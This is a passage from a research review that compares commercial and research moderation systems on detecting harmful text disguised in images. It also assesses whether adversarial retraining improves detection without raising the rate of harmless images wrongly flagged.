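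Those verdicts were fairly unstable. The three colour changes reversed 13.6%, 14.1% and 21.5% of them, compared with 1.3% to 8.1% for the pornographic images. One possible reason is that the flagged memes had lower scores to begin with. A small drop in score is enough to take a picture from just above the threshold to below it, and a meme that only hints at violence would probably score lower than explicit pornography.

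The study counted only changes from unsafe to safe. In the mildest of the three results, about 182 memes lost their flags. If the same colour change also pushed 1.8% of the 10,268 unflagged memes above the threshold, the total number of flags would stay about the same, and the service would be erratic rather than more lenient. The difference hardly matters to someone trying to get a particular meme past the filter, because they can try several versions and post the one that passes.

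The results also don't show how much the words contributed to the flags, because a colour change alters both the lettering and the photograph, and the test included no copies of the memes without the words. If a service stopped flagging a meme after a colour change, it could have failed to read a violent phrase or to recognise the gun in the picture behind it.

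## Whether research models do better than commercial services

A platform dissatisfied with a moderation service can download a research model and run it on its own computers. Two main tests have compared services with research models on pictures of abusive words, and their results conflict on whether doing so would help.

### Two tests with opposite results

When Wang and colleagues ran the OASIS test in March 2023, they knew of no published research model that detected harmful text in pictures, so they built one from free tools. Tesseract extracted the text from each picture, and HateXplain, a BERT model trained to recognise abuse, classified it. They tested this system only on abusive text because they found no public classifiers for spam or pornography.

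The assembled system missed 85% of the altered pictures on average, compared with 41% to 62% for the five services. When the alterations are weighted by how often people used them, it missed 81%, compared with 33% to 52% for the services. It missed every picture for 11 of the 21 alterations, including the unusual font, where Google, Microsoft and Tencent missed no more than 6%. It did best on text set in a column, where it missed 44%.

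HateXplain had already flagged all of these sentences when they were typed text, so most of the misses must have come from errors in Tesseract's transcripts. The 85% therefore reflects one OCR engine more than research models in general. Tesseract also did badly in the test of rotated documents described earlier, where Baidu's free engine did much better, so a platform building a similar system today could probably get better results. It is also unclear which classifier produced the figures, because Wang and colleagues report identical miss rates, for every alteration except animation, for a different BERT model that they trained themselves.

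Qu and colleagues found the opposite order in 2025. They hid hateful messages in scenery and also drew each message plainly. Of the plain pictures, 23 showed words, mostly single slurs, and 39 showed symbols such as swastikas. The table shows how many of these each system flagged, along with the share it flagged of harmless pictures, which were scenes that hid a digit.

| System (published 2025) | Type | Slurs flagged (of 23) | Symbols flagged (of 39) | Harmless pictures flagged |
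|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Service | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Google SafeSearch | Service | 0 | 6 | 3% |
| Microsoft image service | Service | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Microsoft multimodal service | Service | 5 | 17 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Research model | 15 | 9 | 2% |
| Q16 | Research model | 16 | 33 | 17% |
| GPT-4V | General commercial model | 19 | 21 | 10% |
| Gemini 2 | General commercial model | 20 | 35 | 0% |
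| Qwen-VL | General open model | 17 | 32 | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | General open model | 6 | 23 | 0% |

Q16 is an image classifier that researchers have used to find unsafe pictures in large training datasets. The image generator Stable Diffusion has a built-in filter called the safety checker. Q16 and the safety checker each flagged about two thirds of the slurs, while the four commercial services together flagged six in 92 attempts.

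With only 23 pictures, small differences mean little. A service that flags none of them could still have a true catch rate of up to about 13%. But Microsoft flagged five and Q16 flagged sixteen, a gap too large to be due to chance.

### Why the order reversed

The research systems in the two tests work very differently. The OASIS system transcribes a sentence before judging it, so an OCR error can lead to a wrong judgment. Q16 and the safety checker use CLIP to turn the whole picture into a vector, without producing a transcript. Q16 then compares this vector with two others that it learned in training, one for morally acceptable pictures and one for unacceptable ones, and classifies the picture by which one is closer.

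This design suits a single slur in large letters. CLIP learned from captioned web images, many of which probably contained a printed word that also appeared in the caption. A picture filled by one notorious word may therefore get a vector close to the word's meaning. A sentence such as "we know where you live" is much harder, because each word is harmless and the threat depends on their combination. OASIS used whole sentences but did not include Q16 or the safety checker, so neither test measures how well those two handle such a threat.

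The services also had different obstacles. Neither OpenAI's service nor SafeSearch has a hate category for images. GPT-4V, an older model than the one behind OpenAI's service, flagged 19 of the 23 slurs when asked whether they were hateful or offensive. OpenAI's service therefore probably flagged only one because it checks images for few categories, rather than because it couldn't read the text.

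That explanation doesn't apply to Microsoft, whose services do cover hate. But its multimodal service reads text in images only when the developer turns on OCR, and Qu and colleagues do not report whether they did. If OCR was off, the five flags show how the service performs without its main tool for detecting harmful text in images.

The rule for counting a flag favoured the research models. Qu and colleagues counted only the hate category for Microsoft, but any unsafe verdict for OpenAI, Q16 and the safety checker. If a research model flagged a slur as sexual content, that counted as a detection, but the same verdict from Microsoft's service would not have. This matters most for the safety checker, whose list of 20 sensitive concepts includes "nude" and "porn". It flagged 15 slurs but only 9 of the 39 hate symbols, so it may have been reacting to obscene words rather than hate.

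Finally, the two tests chose their harmful texts differently. The OASIS seed filter hid gaps in what a system covers, so that test mostly measured how well systems read text in images. Qu and colleagues gave every system the same messages, whether or not it claimed to detect them, so their 23 pictures mostly measured coverage.

The results for general models suggest that the number of slurs a model flags does not depend mainly on whether it is commercial or open. Gemini 2 and GPT-4V, both commercial, flagged more slurs than either research model. Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 are both open, but Qwen-VL flagged 17 slurs and LLaVA-1.5 flagged 6.

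### How many harmless pictures the research models flag

Q16 caught 16 slurs, but it also flagged 17% of the harmless pictures. The first section's example had 10,000 posts, of which 100 were harmful. At the same rates, Q16 would catch 70 of the harmful posts and flag 1,683 of the harmless ones, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. Microsoft's multimodal service would catch 22 harmful posts and flag few or no harmless ones. A platform with a small team of moderators might well prefer Microsoft's service.

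Q16 flagged 20.9% of the pictures in which scenery concealed hateful words, only slightly more than the 17% it flagged when the scenery concealed digits. In many of those cases, it was probably reacting to the scene or style. It flagged plain slurs at a rate much further above its rate for harmless content, so it must have detected something about the words there.

A low threshold explains the safety checker's score less well, since the checker flagged only 2% of the harmless pictures. But those pictures are a poor control here because they show forests and buildings with a faint digit, not a large printed word. A classifier that reacted to any short word on a plain background could leave nearly all the scenery unflagged and still flag "kettle". Qu and colleagues do not report results for harmless words on plain backgrounds, which would have shown whether the two research models respond to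 slurs in particular.

### The conflict over Google's service

In OASIS, Google's service missed 2% of the abusive sentences written in an unusual font. Two years later, Qu and colleagues reported that Google's service missed every plain slur. Both papers identify the product as SafeSearch.

Bad luck can't explain why Google's service missed all 23 messages. If its text classifier recognised only half of them and its OCR worked as well as in OASIS, the chance of missing all 23 would be about one in five million.

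The most likely explanation is that the two teams tested different set-ups. Wang and colleagues may have combined Google's OCR with a text classifier, while Qu and colleagues used SafeSearch alone. The OASIS results for pictures look like those of a system that extracts text. Google caught every abusive sentence in a rotated picture and missed every one in a mirrored picture. OCR that can correct for rotation but not mirroring would produce this pattern, whereas a classifier that used only a picture's general appearance would be unlikely to treat the two so differently.

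The counting rules may have differed too. Wang and colleagues do not explain which Google outputs they counted as "toxic". Qu and colleagues report that SafeSearch flagged six hate symbols, but do not state which of its five categories they counted. They describe a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and treat "possible" as a flag. They attribute this scale to Microsoft, but it matches the one Alecci and colleagues describe for Google.

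Google could also have changed its product between the tests. Wang and colleagues list the version as "builtin/latest", which does not identify a fixed model that someone could test again.

Microsoft's results conflict in a similar way. In OASIS, its Image Moderation service missed 4% of the abusive sentences in an unusual font, but Qu and colleagues report that a Microsoft product of the same name flagged none of the 23 slurs. These may be two different services, because the categories Qu and colleagues list for theirs, including hate and self-harm, match Microsoft's newer Content Safety product.

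Until someone repeats the tests with a documented set-up, the OASIS figures are best read as showing what Google's technology could do with text in images in 2023. The later result is the better guide for a customer who buys only SafeSearch, and it is consistent with Google's list of categories.

### A larger test of unsafe images

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared services and research models on far more pictures. The researchers, four of whom also worked on the study with the 23 slurs, collected 10,146 real and AI-generated images and labelled them safe or unsafe across 11 categories, including hate, harassment and spam. They excluded images they could not judge, such as those with unidentifiable text, so the dataset tests image moderation in general and provides little evidence about disguised words.

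Their main measure, the F1 score, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of harmful images the system catches, or 100% minus the miss rate.

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

A system that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers its F1 score. The table shows overall scores on UnsafeBench's test images and five other datasets, then scores on only the datasets a system was not trained on. Q16 does not cover sexual content, so the researchers paired it with classifiers that do.

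| System (published November 2025) | F1 on all six datasets | F1 on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision, a retrained LLaVA model | 0.836 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4V | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Q16 with MultiHeaded | 0.823 | 0.740 |
| Q16 with NudeNet | 0.803 | 0.530 |
| Microsoft's content filter | 0.745 | 0.750 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.689 | 0.690 |

On all six datasets, every research system in the table beats the Google and Microsoft services. Much of that advantage comes from testing systems on data they were trained on. Q16 was trained on one of the datasets and NudeNet on another, and both score well below the two services on unseen data. PerspectiveVision still beats both services on unseen data, but it leads GPT-4V by only 0.01 points.

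In the hate category, whether GPT-4V or Q16 does better depends on whether missed images or false flags matter more. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. Q16 has the better F1 score, 0.533 compared with 0.423. These figures imply that only about 43% of Q16's flags and 28% of GPT-4V's were correct. Both also missed some images of well-known symbols, including a tattooed swastika.

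GPT-4V's overall F1 also varied with the prompt. It was 0.61 when the researchers asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.71 when they supplied their definitions and told the model to ignore its own. That difference is larger than most gaps between neighbouring systems in the table.

### Newer research models and their policies

Some newer research models let the user write the rules. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents two vision-language models that take a picture and a written policy and return a verdict, a category and a short explanation. The default policy has nine categories, one of which covers hate, humiliation and harassment. To teach the models to follow changes in the policy, the researchers took unsafe pictures, changed the policy to allow the relevant category, and relabelled the pictures "safe".

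With LlavaGuard, a platform could write a rule that covers words in images, which it cannot do with SafeSearch. It is unclear whether LlavaGuard would apply such a rule reliably. Helff and colleagues designed its categories for visual content and took its pictures from a database of morally charged images and from web searches. They report that LlavaGuard outperforms other safeguards, and they criticise OpenAI's service as inaccurate and inflexible. Their comparison covers image safety as a whole, so it does not show that LlavaGuard is better at detecting harmful text.

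Google's ShieldGemma 2 covers a narrower range of harms by default. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) lists policies for sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as bomb-making instructions, but none for hate or harassment. Users can write their own policies, but Google trained the model only for these three. The paper also places pictures with overlaid text outside the model's scope when the harm comes from the combination of words and image, as in the meme about taking out the rubbish written across a photograph of refugees.

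Google compared ShieldGemma 2 with LlavaGuard and GPT-4o mini on about 500 generated images per policy. The next table shows the results for violence. Google published precision and recall, and the false-positive rates are calculated from these and the share of images that were violent (32%).

| System (April 2025) | Policy in the prompt | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
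| ShieldGemma 2 | Google's | 9.6% | about 10% | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Google's | 0% | about 70% | 57.3 |
| LlavaGuard | Google's | 0% | about 71% | 57.0 |
| LlavaGuard | Its own | 0% | about 81% | 53.8 |

ShieldGemma 2 had the highest miss rate, but GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard missed less by flagging most images, including most of the harmless ones. Google would have misled readers if it had reported only misses, as OASIS does.

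The comparison still favours Google's model. Google created the test images with its own generation system, labelled them under its own policy, and trained ShieldGemma 2 on similar material. Many of LlavaGuard's false positives may be pictures that its own rules would forbid. On sexual images, replacing LlavaGuard's policy with Google's raised its F1 score from 63.0 to 80.0. Google also chose the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2, but using the model's plain "Yes" or "No" answers instead lowered its score by only 0.8%.

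Neither model has a published result on harmful text that can be compared with those of the commercial services. Alecci and colleagues left both out of their July 2026 test because the models need suitable hardware, and they named open models as a subject for future work.

### An industrial model trained on disguised text

In *Xuanwu*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a model built for disguised text. They work at Hello Group, a Chinese social media company that has to find contact details and advertisements that users hide in pictures. Xuanwu has about two billion parameters, so it is small and cheap to run. It cuts each picture into up to 12 tiles and examines them alongside a smaller copy of the whole picture, so that shrinking the picture does not erase small letters.

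The team tested it on 2,504 pictures with eight kinds of disguise. They measured character recall, the share of rule-breaking characters that a model transcribed. InternVL 3.5 is an open, general-purpose model of similar size.

| Kind of picture (March 2026) | Pictures | InternVL 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Xuanwu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text blended into an AI-generated image | 191 | 14.3% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
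| Combined layouts | 98 | 58.1% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| Handwriting | 791 | 80.2% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Long images | 60 | 57.3% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Visual noise | 357 | 55.1% | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| Small text | 380 | 77.3% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Warped text | 243 | 59.0% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Heavy watermarks | 384 | 61.4% | 63.8% | 93.1% |
| **Overall** | **2,504** | **64.8%** | **76.7%** | **82.8%** |

Xuanwu, a small specialised model, read more of the disguised text than Gemini, a leading commercial model of 2025. About three quarters of its lead comes from heavily watermarked pictures. Without them, Xuanwu scores 80.9% and Gemini 79.1%. Xuanwu's training included tens of thousands of artificial examples, made mainly from text distorted by watermarks, so one would expect its advantage to be greatest on these pictures. Gemini received no special training for the test, and it had helped to label and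 rewrite some of Xuanwu's training data. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating the result as proof that Xuanwu is better in general.

These scores also measure reading rather than moderation. In SmuggleBench, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the harmful words in 44.4% of handwritten images, about half its character recall here. Much of the difference could come from how the two scores are calculated. If a model reads each character correctly 89.5% of the time and errors are independent, it will read an entire seven-character message correctly only 46% of the time.

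Zhang and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 0.08% for Xuanwu, but they do not describe the harmless images used to measure it or report a rate for Gemini. In a separate test of moderation decisions, Xuanwu caught 98.0% of the images that the company classes as "high-risk", while InternVL 3.5 caught 7.9%. Xuanwu had trained on the company's definitions and InternVL had not, so the gap shows the value of learning one platform's rules but is weak evidence of which model would do better under another platform's rules.

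### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give every system the same pictures. That rules out the OASIS seed filter, which gives each system a different set. The pictures should include whole sentences as well as single slurs, along with the plain copies that OASIS lacked. None of the systems should have trained on any of the pictures.

The systems also need to be tested against the same policy. Otherwise the test mixes up what a company chose to sell with what its technology can do. Both are useful for a buyer to know, but they are separate questions. A tester can restrict the comparison to categories that every system covers, or write one policy and give it to every model that accepts instructions. For a service that checks only typed text for hate, the tester could run OCR on the image and submit the transcript, but would need to label this as a separate set-up in the results.

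In SmuggleBench, Li and colleagues gave every model the same pictures and instructions. The largest open model's miss rate fell between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these are general models rather than moderation services, and the miss rates do not measure how many harmless pictures each would flag.

Finally, the tester has to match the systems' false-positive rates. To do this, the tester renders harmless sentences as images in the same styles as the harmful ones and adjusts each system until it flags, say, 1% of them. The miss rates show which system better distinguishes harmful text from harmless text only if the false-positive rates match. ShieldGemma 2 is easy to adjust because it turns the relative likelihood of "Yes" and "No" into a continuous score. SafeSearch offers only a few verbal levels, so the tester would have to measure its false-positive rate at one level and adjust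 the research model to match.

Measuring a low false-positive rate accurately takes many more harmless pictures than most of these studies used. With 1,000 harmless pictures, a measured rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. With 100, a system that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures has more than a one-in-three chance of flagging none.

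## Whether retraining on generated test images works without losing accuracy

Every generated picture that a moderation system misses can be used as a training example, because it already has a correct label. Adversarial retraining means training a model further on inputs that fooled it, using the correct labels. In 2023 Wang and colleagues did this with pictures from OASIS and concluded that their system became much harder to fool without losing accuracy. The miss rates did fall steeply, but the evidence on accuracy is much weaker because it includes no harmless sentences drawn as pictures.

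### How the OASIS experiment worked

To build an abuse detector, Wang and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 60% of a set of 24,802 English tweets (about 14,900). They used another 20% to choose the best version and kept the last 20% (about 5,000) as a test set. Tesseract transcribed the text in pictures for the classifier. The researchers then generated altered pictures and randomly picked 1,000 that had fooled Tesseract and the classifier together.

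The researchers paired each picture with its correct text to train the network in Tesseract that reads characters. They then added each picture's text, labelled harmful, to the training tweets and retrained the classifier on the enlarged set. About one in 16 of the classifier's training texts now came from OASIS.

| Alteration (published August 2023) | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
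|---|---|---|
| Scribbling | 76% | 16% |
| Reversed reading order | 58% | 4% |
| Blurring | 100% | 24% |
| Rotated picture | 100% | 14% |
| Mirrored picture | 100% | 36% |
| Harmless pictures alongside | 46% | 4% |
| Lines through the text | 100% | 12% |
| Message buried in harmless text | 100% | 28% |
| Individually rotated letters | 100% | 6% |
| Text in a circle | 82% | 16% |
| **Plain average of 20 types** | **84%** | **14%** |
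| **Average weighted by use** | **81%** | **16%** |

The averages exclude animation because the paper reports no result for it after retraining. The drop from 100% to 6% that Wang and colleagues highlight in their introduction is for individually rotated letters, which improved more than any other type. Mirrored text remained the hardest, followed by messages buried in harmless text. With about 50 pictures per type, the 36% for mirrored text has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but the overall improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

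The starting figures are less certain because they match those for a different classifier, HateXplain, in every row. If Wang and colleagues copied them from the earlier test by mistake, the table compares two different systems. That would probably matter little for the averages, because both systems used Tesseract, which caused most of the misses.

It is also unclear whether the OCR, the classifier or both improved, because the researchers retrained them together and did not test either change alone. Better OCR would explain the gain on unusual fonts or struck-through letters. It is a less obvious explanation for messages buried in harmless text, where the letters are intact and the classifier has to pick out the ones that matter. Text in a circle is also puzzling, because the difficulty starts when the software has to find the letters and put them in order, before it reads them.

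### What the accuracy test leaves out

Wang and colleagues describe accuracy on the original test set after retraining as "on par" in their results and "identical" in their conclusion, but give no figure. The more serious problem is that this test set consists of ordinary tweets.

The claim of unchanged accuracy seems to apply only to the classifier, because the test used typed tweets, which do not need OCR. That test would not have shown whether extra training on 1,000 distorted pictures made Tesseract worse at reading plain print.

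The robustness test also contains no altered harmless text, and the researchers added none to the training data. A system could therefore have passed both tests by learning to treat garbled text as harmful. The table compares such a system with one that learned to read the words.

| What the system learned | Altered harmful pictures | Ordinary typed tweets | Altered harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
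| To read the words despite the alteration | Mostly caught | Accuracy unchanged | Mostly passed |
| That garbled text is harmful | Mostly caught | Accuracy unchanged | Mostly flagged |
| **Did the experiment test this?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Only the last column distinguishes the two systems. Without it, the drop from 84% to 14% could reflect better reading, a greater tendency to flag anything hard to read, or both.

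The OCR could also have introduced this bias. Recognisers often use context to choose between similar letters, which is how "VEICHLES" became "VEHICLES" in an earlier example. A recogniser further trained on 1,000 abusive sentences might transcribe an unclear word as an insult. The classifier would then flag a sentence the user never wrote, even though it had classified the transcribed text correctly. A blurred photograph of harmless text, such as a shopping list, might trigger this error, but an untouched tweet would not.

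### The same generator made the training and test pictures

OASIS applies many of its alterations the same way every time. For example, it uses a single prepared scribble and rotates every rotated picture by the same angle. A recogniser can therefore learn to ignore that scribble without learning to ignore scribbles in general, so the fall from 76% to 16% is weaker evidence about how the system would handle real users' scribbles.

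The training and test pictures may also share sentences. Wang and colleagues divided the tweets into training and test sets, but they do not report whether the generated training and test pictures used different tweets. If the system trained on a blurred picture of an abusive tweet and was then tested on the same tweet with lines through it, the classifier would already have seen those exact words labelled "harmful" and might recognise them from a rough transcript.

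The seed filter keeps only sentences that a system flags when they are typed as text. If the researchers applied it again after retraining, they may have tested the retrained system on a somewhat different set of sentences.

### The two missing controls

The test with altered harmless sentences, suggested earlier for OASIS itself, would also show whether retraining had made the system flag too many harmless images. Applying each of the 20 alterations to 50 harmless sentences would give 1,000 images. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of them, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The tester should run it before and after retraining, because the change in the rate of wrong flags matters as much as the final rate.

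The researchers could also add altered harmless sentences to the training data. If half of the scribbled examples are harmless, a scribble alone no longer predicts the label. This would remove the easiest alternative to reading the words, but it would not guarantee that the system learned to read them.

The other missing control is a test on alterations left out of training. For example, a researcher could retrain the system without blurred pictures and then test it on them. If misses still fell sharply, the system would have learned something more general than how to undo particular distortions.

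Such a test needs to keep similar alterations together, because a system trained on individually rotated letters has already had some practice with rotated pictures. A researcher could leave out one of OASIS's three levels (character, paragraph or picture) at a time, which would take only three extra rounds of retraining.

People can switch methods, so the result for unfamiliar alterations matters a great deal in practice. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) gives a rough baseline for typed text. Altering the text lowered the accuracy of existing detectors by 10 to 45 percentage points. OpenAI's service scored 50.8% on text with look-alike characters, which the paper describes as close to random guessing.

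### Retraining on typed text

The MTTM study does report accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the same tweets and the same kind of BERT classifier as in the OASIS experiment. They added 300 altered texts that had fooled the classifier, all labelled harmful, and retrained it.

Retraining on generated test images cut the average miss rate over 11 single alterations from 56% to 2%. The highest miss rate among them after retraining was 5.9%, for replacing a word with one from another language. The miss rate for combined alterations fell from 81.4% to 3.5%. Accuracy on the original test set fell from 91.5% to 91.2%.

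On a test set of about 5,000 tweets, a drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points means a net increase of about 15 errors. That net figure could include a large rise in false positives, mostly offset by fewer misses. For example, if 1,000 of the tweets were harmless and retraining led to 100 fewer misses and 115 more false positives, accuracy would still fall by only 0.3 points, but the false-positive rate would rise by 11.5 points. Such a shift is plausible because every added example was harmful. Separate miss and false-positive rates would show whether it happened.

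MTTM's low miss rates may also be partly due to memorisation. The researchers chose 20 target words for each dataset, and most of the alterations change only those words. Ten kinds of alteration applied to 20 words give about 200 altered forms, if each alteration always produces the same result. The 300 training texts could have included many of them. In that case, retraining worked much like adding those forms to a list of banned words. This would be useful to a platform whose users keep altering the same words in the same ways, but it might not help with other words.

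Wang and colleagues varied the number of target words from 10 to 50 to measure how many errors MTTM could find. They did not report how the retrained classifier performed on words outside its training set.

To explain how BERT copes with misspellings, they note that it splits "helllo" into "hell" and "lo". A classifier that has learned to look for insults in broken-up words could easily treat this harmless greeting as suspicious.

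*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured how often retraining led to false positives. The researchers retrained GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, on 10, 20 or 40 examples of altered Chinese text. The alterations split characters into their components, replaced words with the initials of their pronunciation, or swapped words for emoji.

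| Training examples (May 2025) | Split characters caught | Initials caught | Emoji caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| 20 | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 32.8% |
| 40 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

Ten examples were enough to bring the miss rate below 5% for all three alterations, but retraining on them also made the model flag nearly a third of unaltered, harmless texts. One was a compliment to someone who runs five kilometres a day, in which the writer used emoji and joked that their own legs would break.

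Yang and colleagues also checked whether the model understood the altered text, and found that it misinterpreted 43% to 74% of cases, depending on the alteration. The model often flagged a text correctly but misunderstood it, so miss rates alone would have made the retraining look successful.

The tiny training sets probably explain part of the accuracy loss, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might work better. In the MTTM experiment, the classifier was trained on about 50 original tweets for every added text, which may have kept its classification of ordinary text stable. Neither experiment tested altered harmless examples separately, but the later audio study did.

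### A vision-language model that may have learned the style

The OASIS experiment retrained an OCR engine and a text classifier, both old by current standards. In a study published in April 2026, Li and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters. They split the 1,700 harmful images in SmuggleBench and 1,700 safe images from the web evenly between a training set and a test set, so each set had 850 of each.

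After retraining, the average miss rate fell from 95.0% to 13.5%. The false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2% (from about 14 of the 850 safe test images to about 70). The text extraction rate rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%.

Li and colleagues infer that the model mainly learned what disguised images look like, because it flagged many images without fully transcribing their words. It flagged 75.5% of the low-contrast images but transcribed the words in only 4.6%, so it flagged at least 70.9% without a complete transcript. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each type.

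| Type of image (April 2026) | Missed before | Missed after | Transcribed before | Transcribed after | Flagged without full transcript, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 98.1% | 2.4% | 26.5% | 44.6% | 53.0% |
| Low contrast | 99.0% | 24.5% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 70.9% |
| Handwriting | 87.5% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 29.3% | 64.9% |
| Words formed by scenery | 97.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 75.6% |
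| Buried in other text | 91.7% | 25.0% | 36.2% | 61.7% | 13.3% |
| Disguised as an everyday object | 97.6% | 4.8% | 59.5% | 72.6% | 22.6% |
| **Average of the nine types** | **95.0%** | **13.5%** | **24.8%** | **34.9%** | **51.6%** |

On average, the model flagged at least half of the harmful images without fully transcribing their words. These images made up about 60% of everything it caught.

The model may still have read some of the text in the images it caught, because a model can recognise a threat from an incomplete transcript. The evidence that it learned the images' style is therefore strongest for scenery and low contrast, where it transcribed very little but still caught most of the images. The evidence is weakest for text disguised as an everyday object, because the model could already transcribe most of that text before retraining and may only have learned to treat such messages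 as harmful.

Every disguised image in the training data was harmful, and the safe images were ordinary pictures from the web. The model could therefore do well by recognizing the style of the disguised images, such as faint lettering or an oddly textured landscape, without reading the letters.

For the same reason, the 8.2% false-positive rate probably understates the problem for some users. It doesn't show how often the model would flag a handwritten recipe, the small print on a concert poster or a picture of a forest where the trees spell "HAPPY BIRTHDAY". If the model did learn style, it would flag these more often than ordinary photographs.

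Moderation systems are sometimes right to react to the style of text in an image. Someone who hides words in a picture of a forest has usually done so on purpose, and a platform might reasonably want a person to look at it. But people use handwriting and small print every day for reasons unrelated to moderation. To decide whether a style is a useful warning sign, a platform would first need to know how many harmless posts share it.

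### What retraining would cost on a million images

SmuggleBench's test set is half harmful, whereas most uploads to a platform are harmless. Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 1,000 contain disguised harmful text and the other 999,000 are harmless. If Li and colleagues' average rates applied, the results would be:

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
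| Harmful images caught | 50 | 865 | +815 |
| Harmful images missed | 950 | 135 | −815 |
| Harmless images flagged | 15,984 | 81,918 | +65,934 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.3% | 1.0% | +0.7 points |

The platform would catch 815 more harmful images but wrongly flag about 66,000 more harmless ones, or about 81 extra false flags for each extra catch. Reviewing those false flags at ten seconds each would take moderators 183 hours. If the platform removed flagged images automatically, it would remove all of these harmless images.

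The retrained model is nevertheless better at telling the two groups apart. Before retraining, it flagged harmful images about three times as often as harmless ones. Afterwards, it flagged them more than ten times as often, which is why the share of correct flags rose. Retraining still has a drawback because there are so many harmless images.

The result depends heavily on how common disguised harmful text is:

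| Disguised harmful images per million | Extra harmful images caught | Extra harmless images flagged | Extra false flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | about 66,000 | 810 |
| 1,000 | 815 | about 66,000 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 8,150 | about 65,000 | 8 |

No published count shows which row is closest to a real platform. A service that people use to advertise illegal goods might resemble the last row, while a photo-sharing site for families might have fewer cases than the first. The acceptable number of unnecessary reviews also depends on the harm. Eight hundred could be worth it to find one credible threat of violence, but probably not to find one spam message.

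A platform might improve the trade-off by raising the threshold for flagging an image. Li and colleagues asked the model for a "Safe" or "Unsafe" verdict and reported a single pair of miss and false-positive rates, so their results don't show how many of the additional harmful images the retrained model would still catch if it were adjusted to flag only 1.6% of harmless images, as the original model did.

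### Training on harmless pictures in the same style

Qu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hateful messages hidden in scenery, using 1,571 hateful pictures and about 1,500 harmless ones made with the same kind of illusion. In the harmless pictures, the scenery formed digits, objects such as an apple or a chair, or the names of such things. A classifier that flagged every picture with something hidden in it would be right only about half the time on this data.

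The researchers built the classifier on CLIP and compared two ways of classifying pictures from its output. Linear probing adds a simple layer that weighs the numbers in CLIP's picture vector. Prompt learning, the method Q16 uses, compares that vector with two learned vectors. The researchers tried each method with CLIP unchanged and with all of CLIP retrained. They trained on 80% of the pictures and tested on the other 20%, or roughly 600.

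| Method (published 2025) | CLIP itself | Accuracy | Miss rate | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Unchanged | 62.2% | 41.7% | 34% |
| Prompt learning | Unchanged | 63.7% | 58.3% | 14% |
| Linear probing | Retrained | 82.3% | 15.3% | 20% |
| Prompt learning | Retrained | 93.8% | 5.3% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Qu and colleagues report, assuming half the test set was harmful. With CLIP unchanged, neither method did much better than guessing, which fits the team's earlier finding that CLIP's image vectors mostly represent the scene. Retraining CLIP itself improved the results considerably, so the encoder can learn to detect at least some hidden shapes.

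This is better evidence of reading than the SmuggleBench result, because the classifier could not rely on a picture's style. But it may have learned to recognise particular messages. The hateful pictures contain only 62 messages, each appearing in an average of 25 pictures. If the researchers split the pictures into training and test sets at random, nearly every message in the test set also appeared in about 20 training pictures. The classifier could then do well by memorising the shapes of those 62 messages, much as the MTTM classifier could have memorised altered forms of 20 words.

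A stronger test would leave some messages out of training and use them only in the final test. This would show whether the classifier could flag a forest that spelled out a slur absent from its training data, or accept the word "kettle" as harmless if its harmless training examples had included only digits, apples and chairs. A tester could also hold back some of the 30 background scenes. Qu and colleagues warn that their dataset may be too small for training and could lead to overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't apply elsewhere.

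The estimated 7% false-positive rate also covers only illusions, because the test included no other harmless pictures. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues tested ordinary pictures but no harmless ones in the disguised styles. A platform would need both figures, because most of its uploads are ordinary and some of its users make harmless illusions.

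### Retraining when the test differs from the training

Computer scientists have studied adversarial training for years on image classifiers unrelated to moderation. Much of this work concerns barely noticeable changes to images, which a program calculates from a model's inner workings. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) list three known drawbacks of training on such images: it can considerably reduce accuracy on unaltered images, it takes longer, and it sometimes fails against kinds of attack absent from training. Other researchers are trying to avoid the loss of accuracy. For example, *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes adding "dummy" classes to the classifier.

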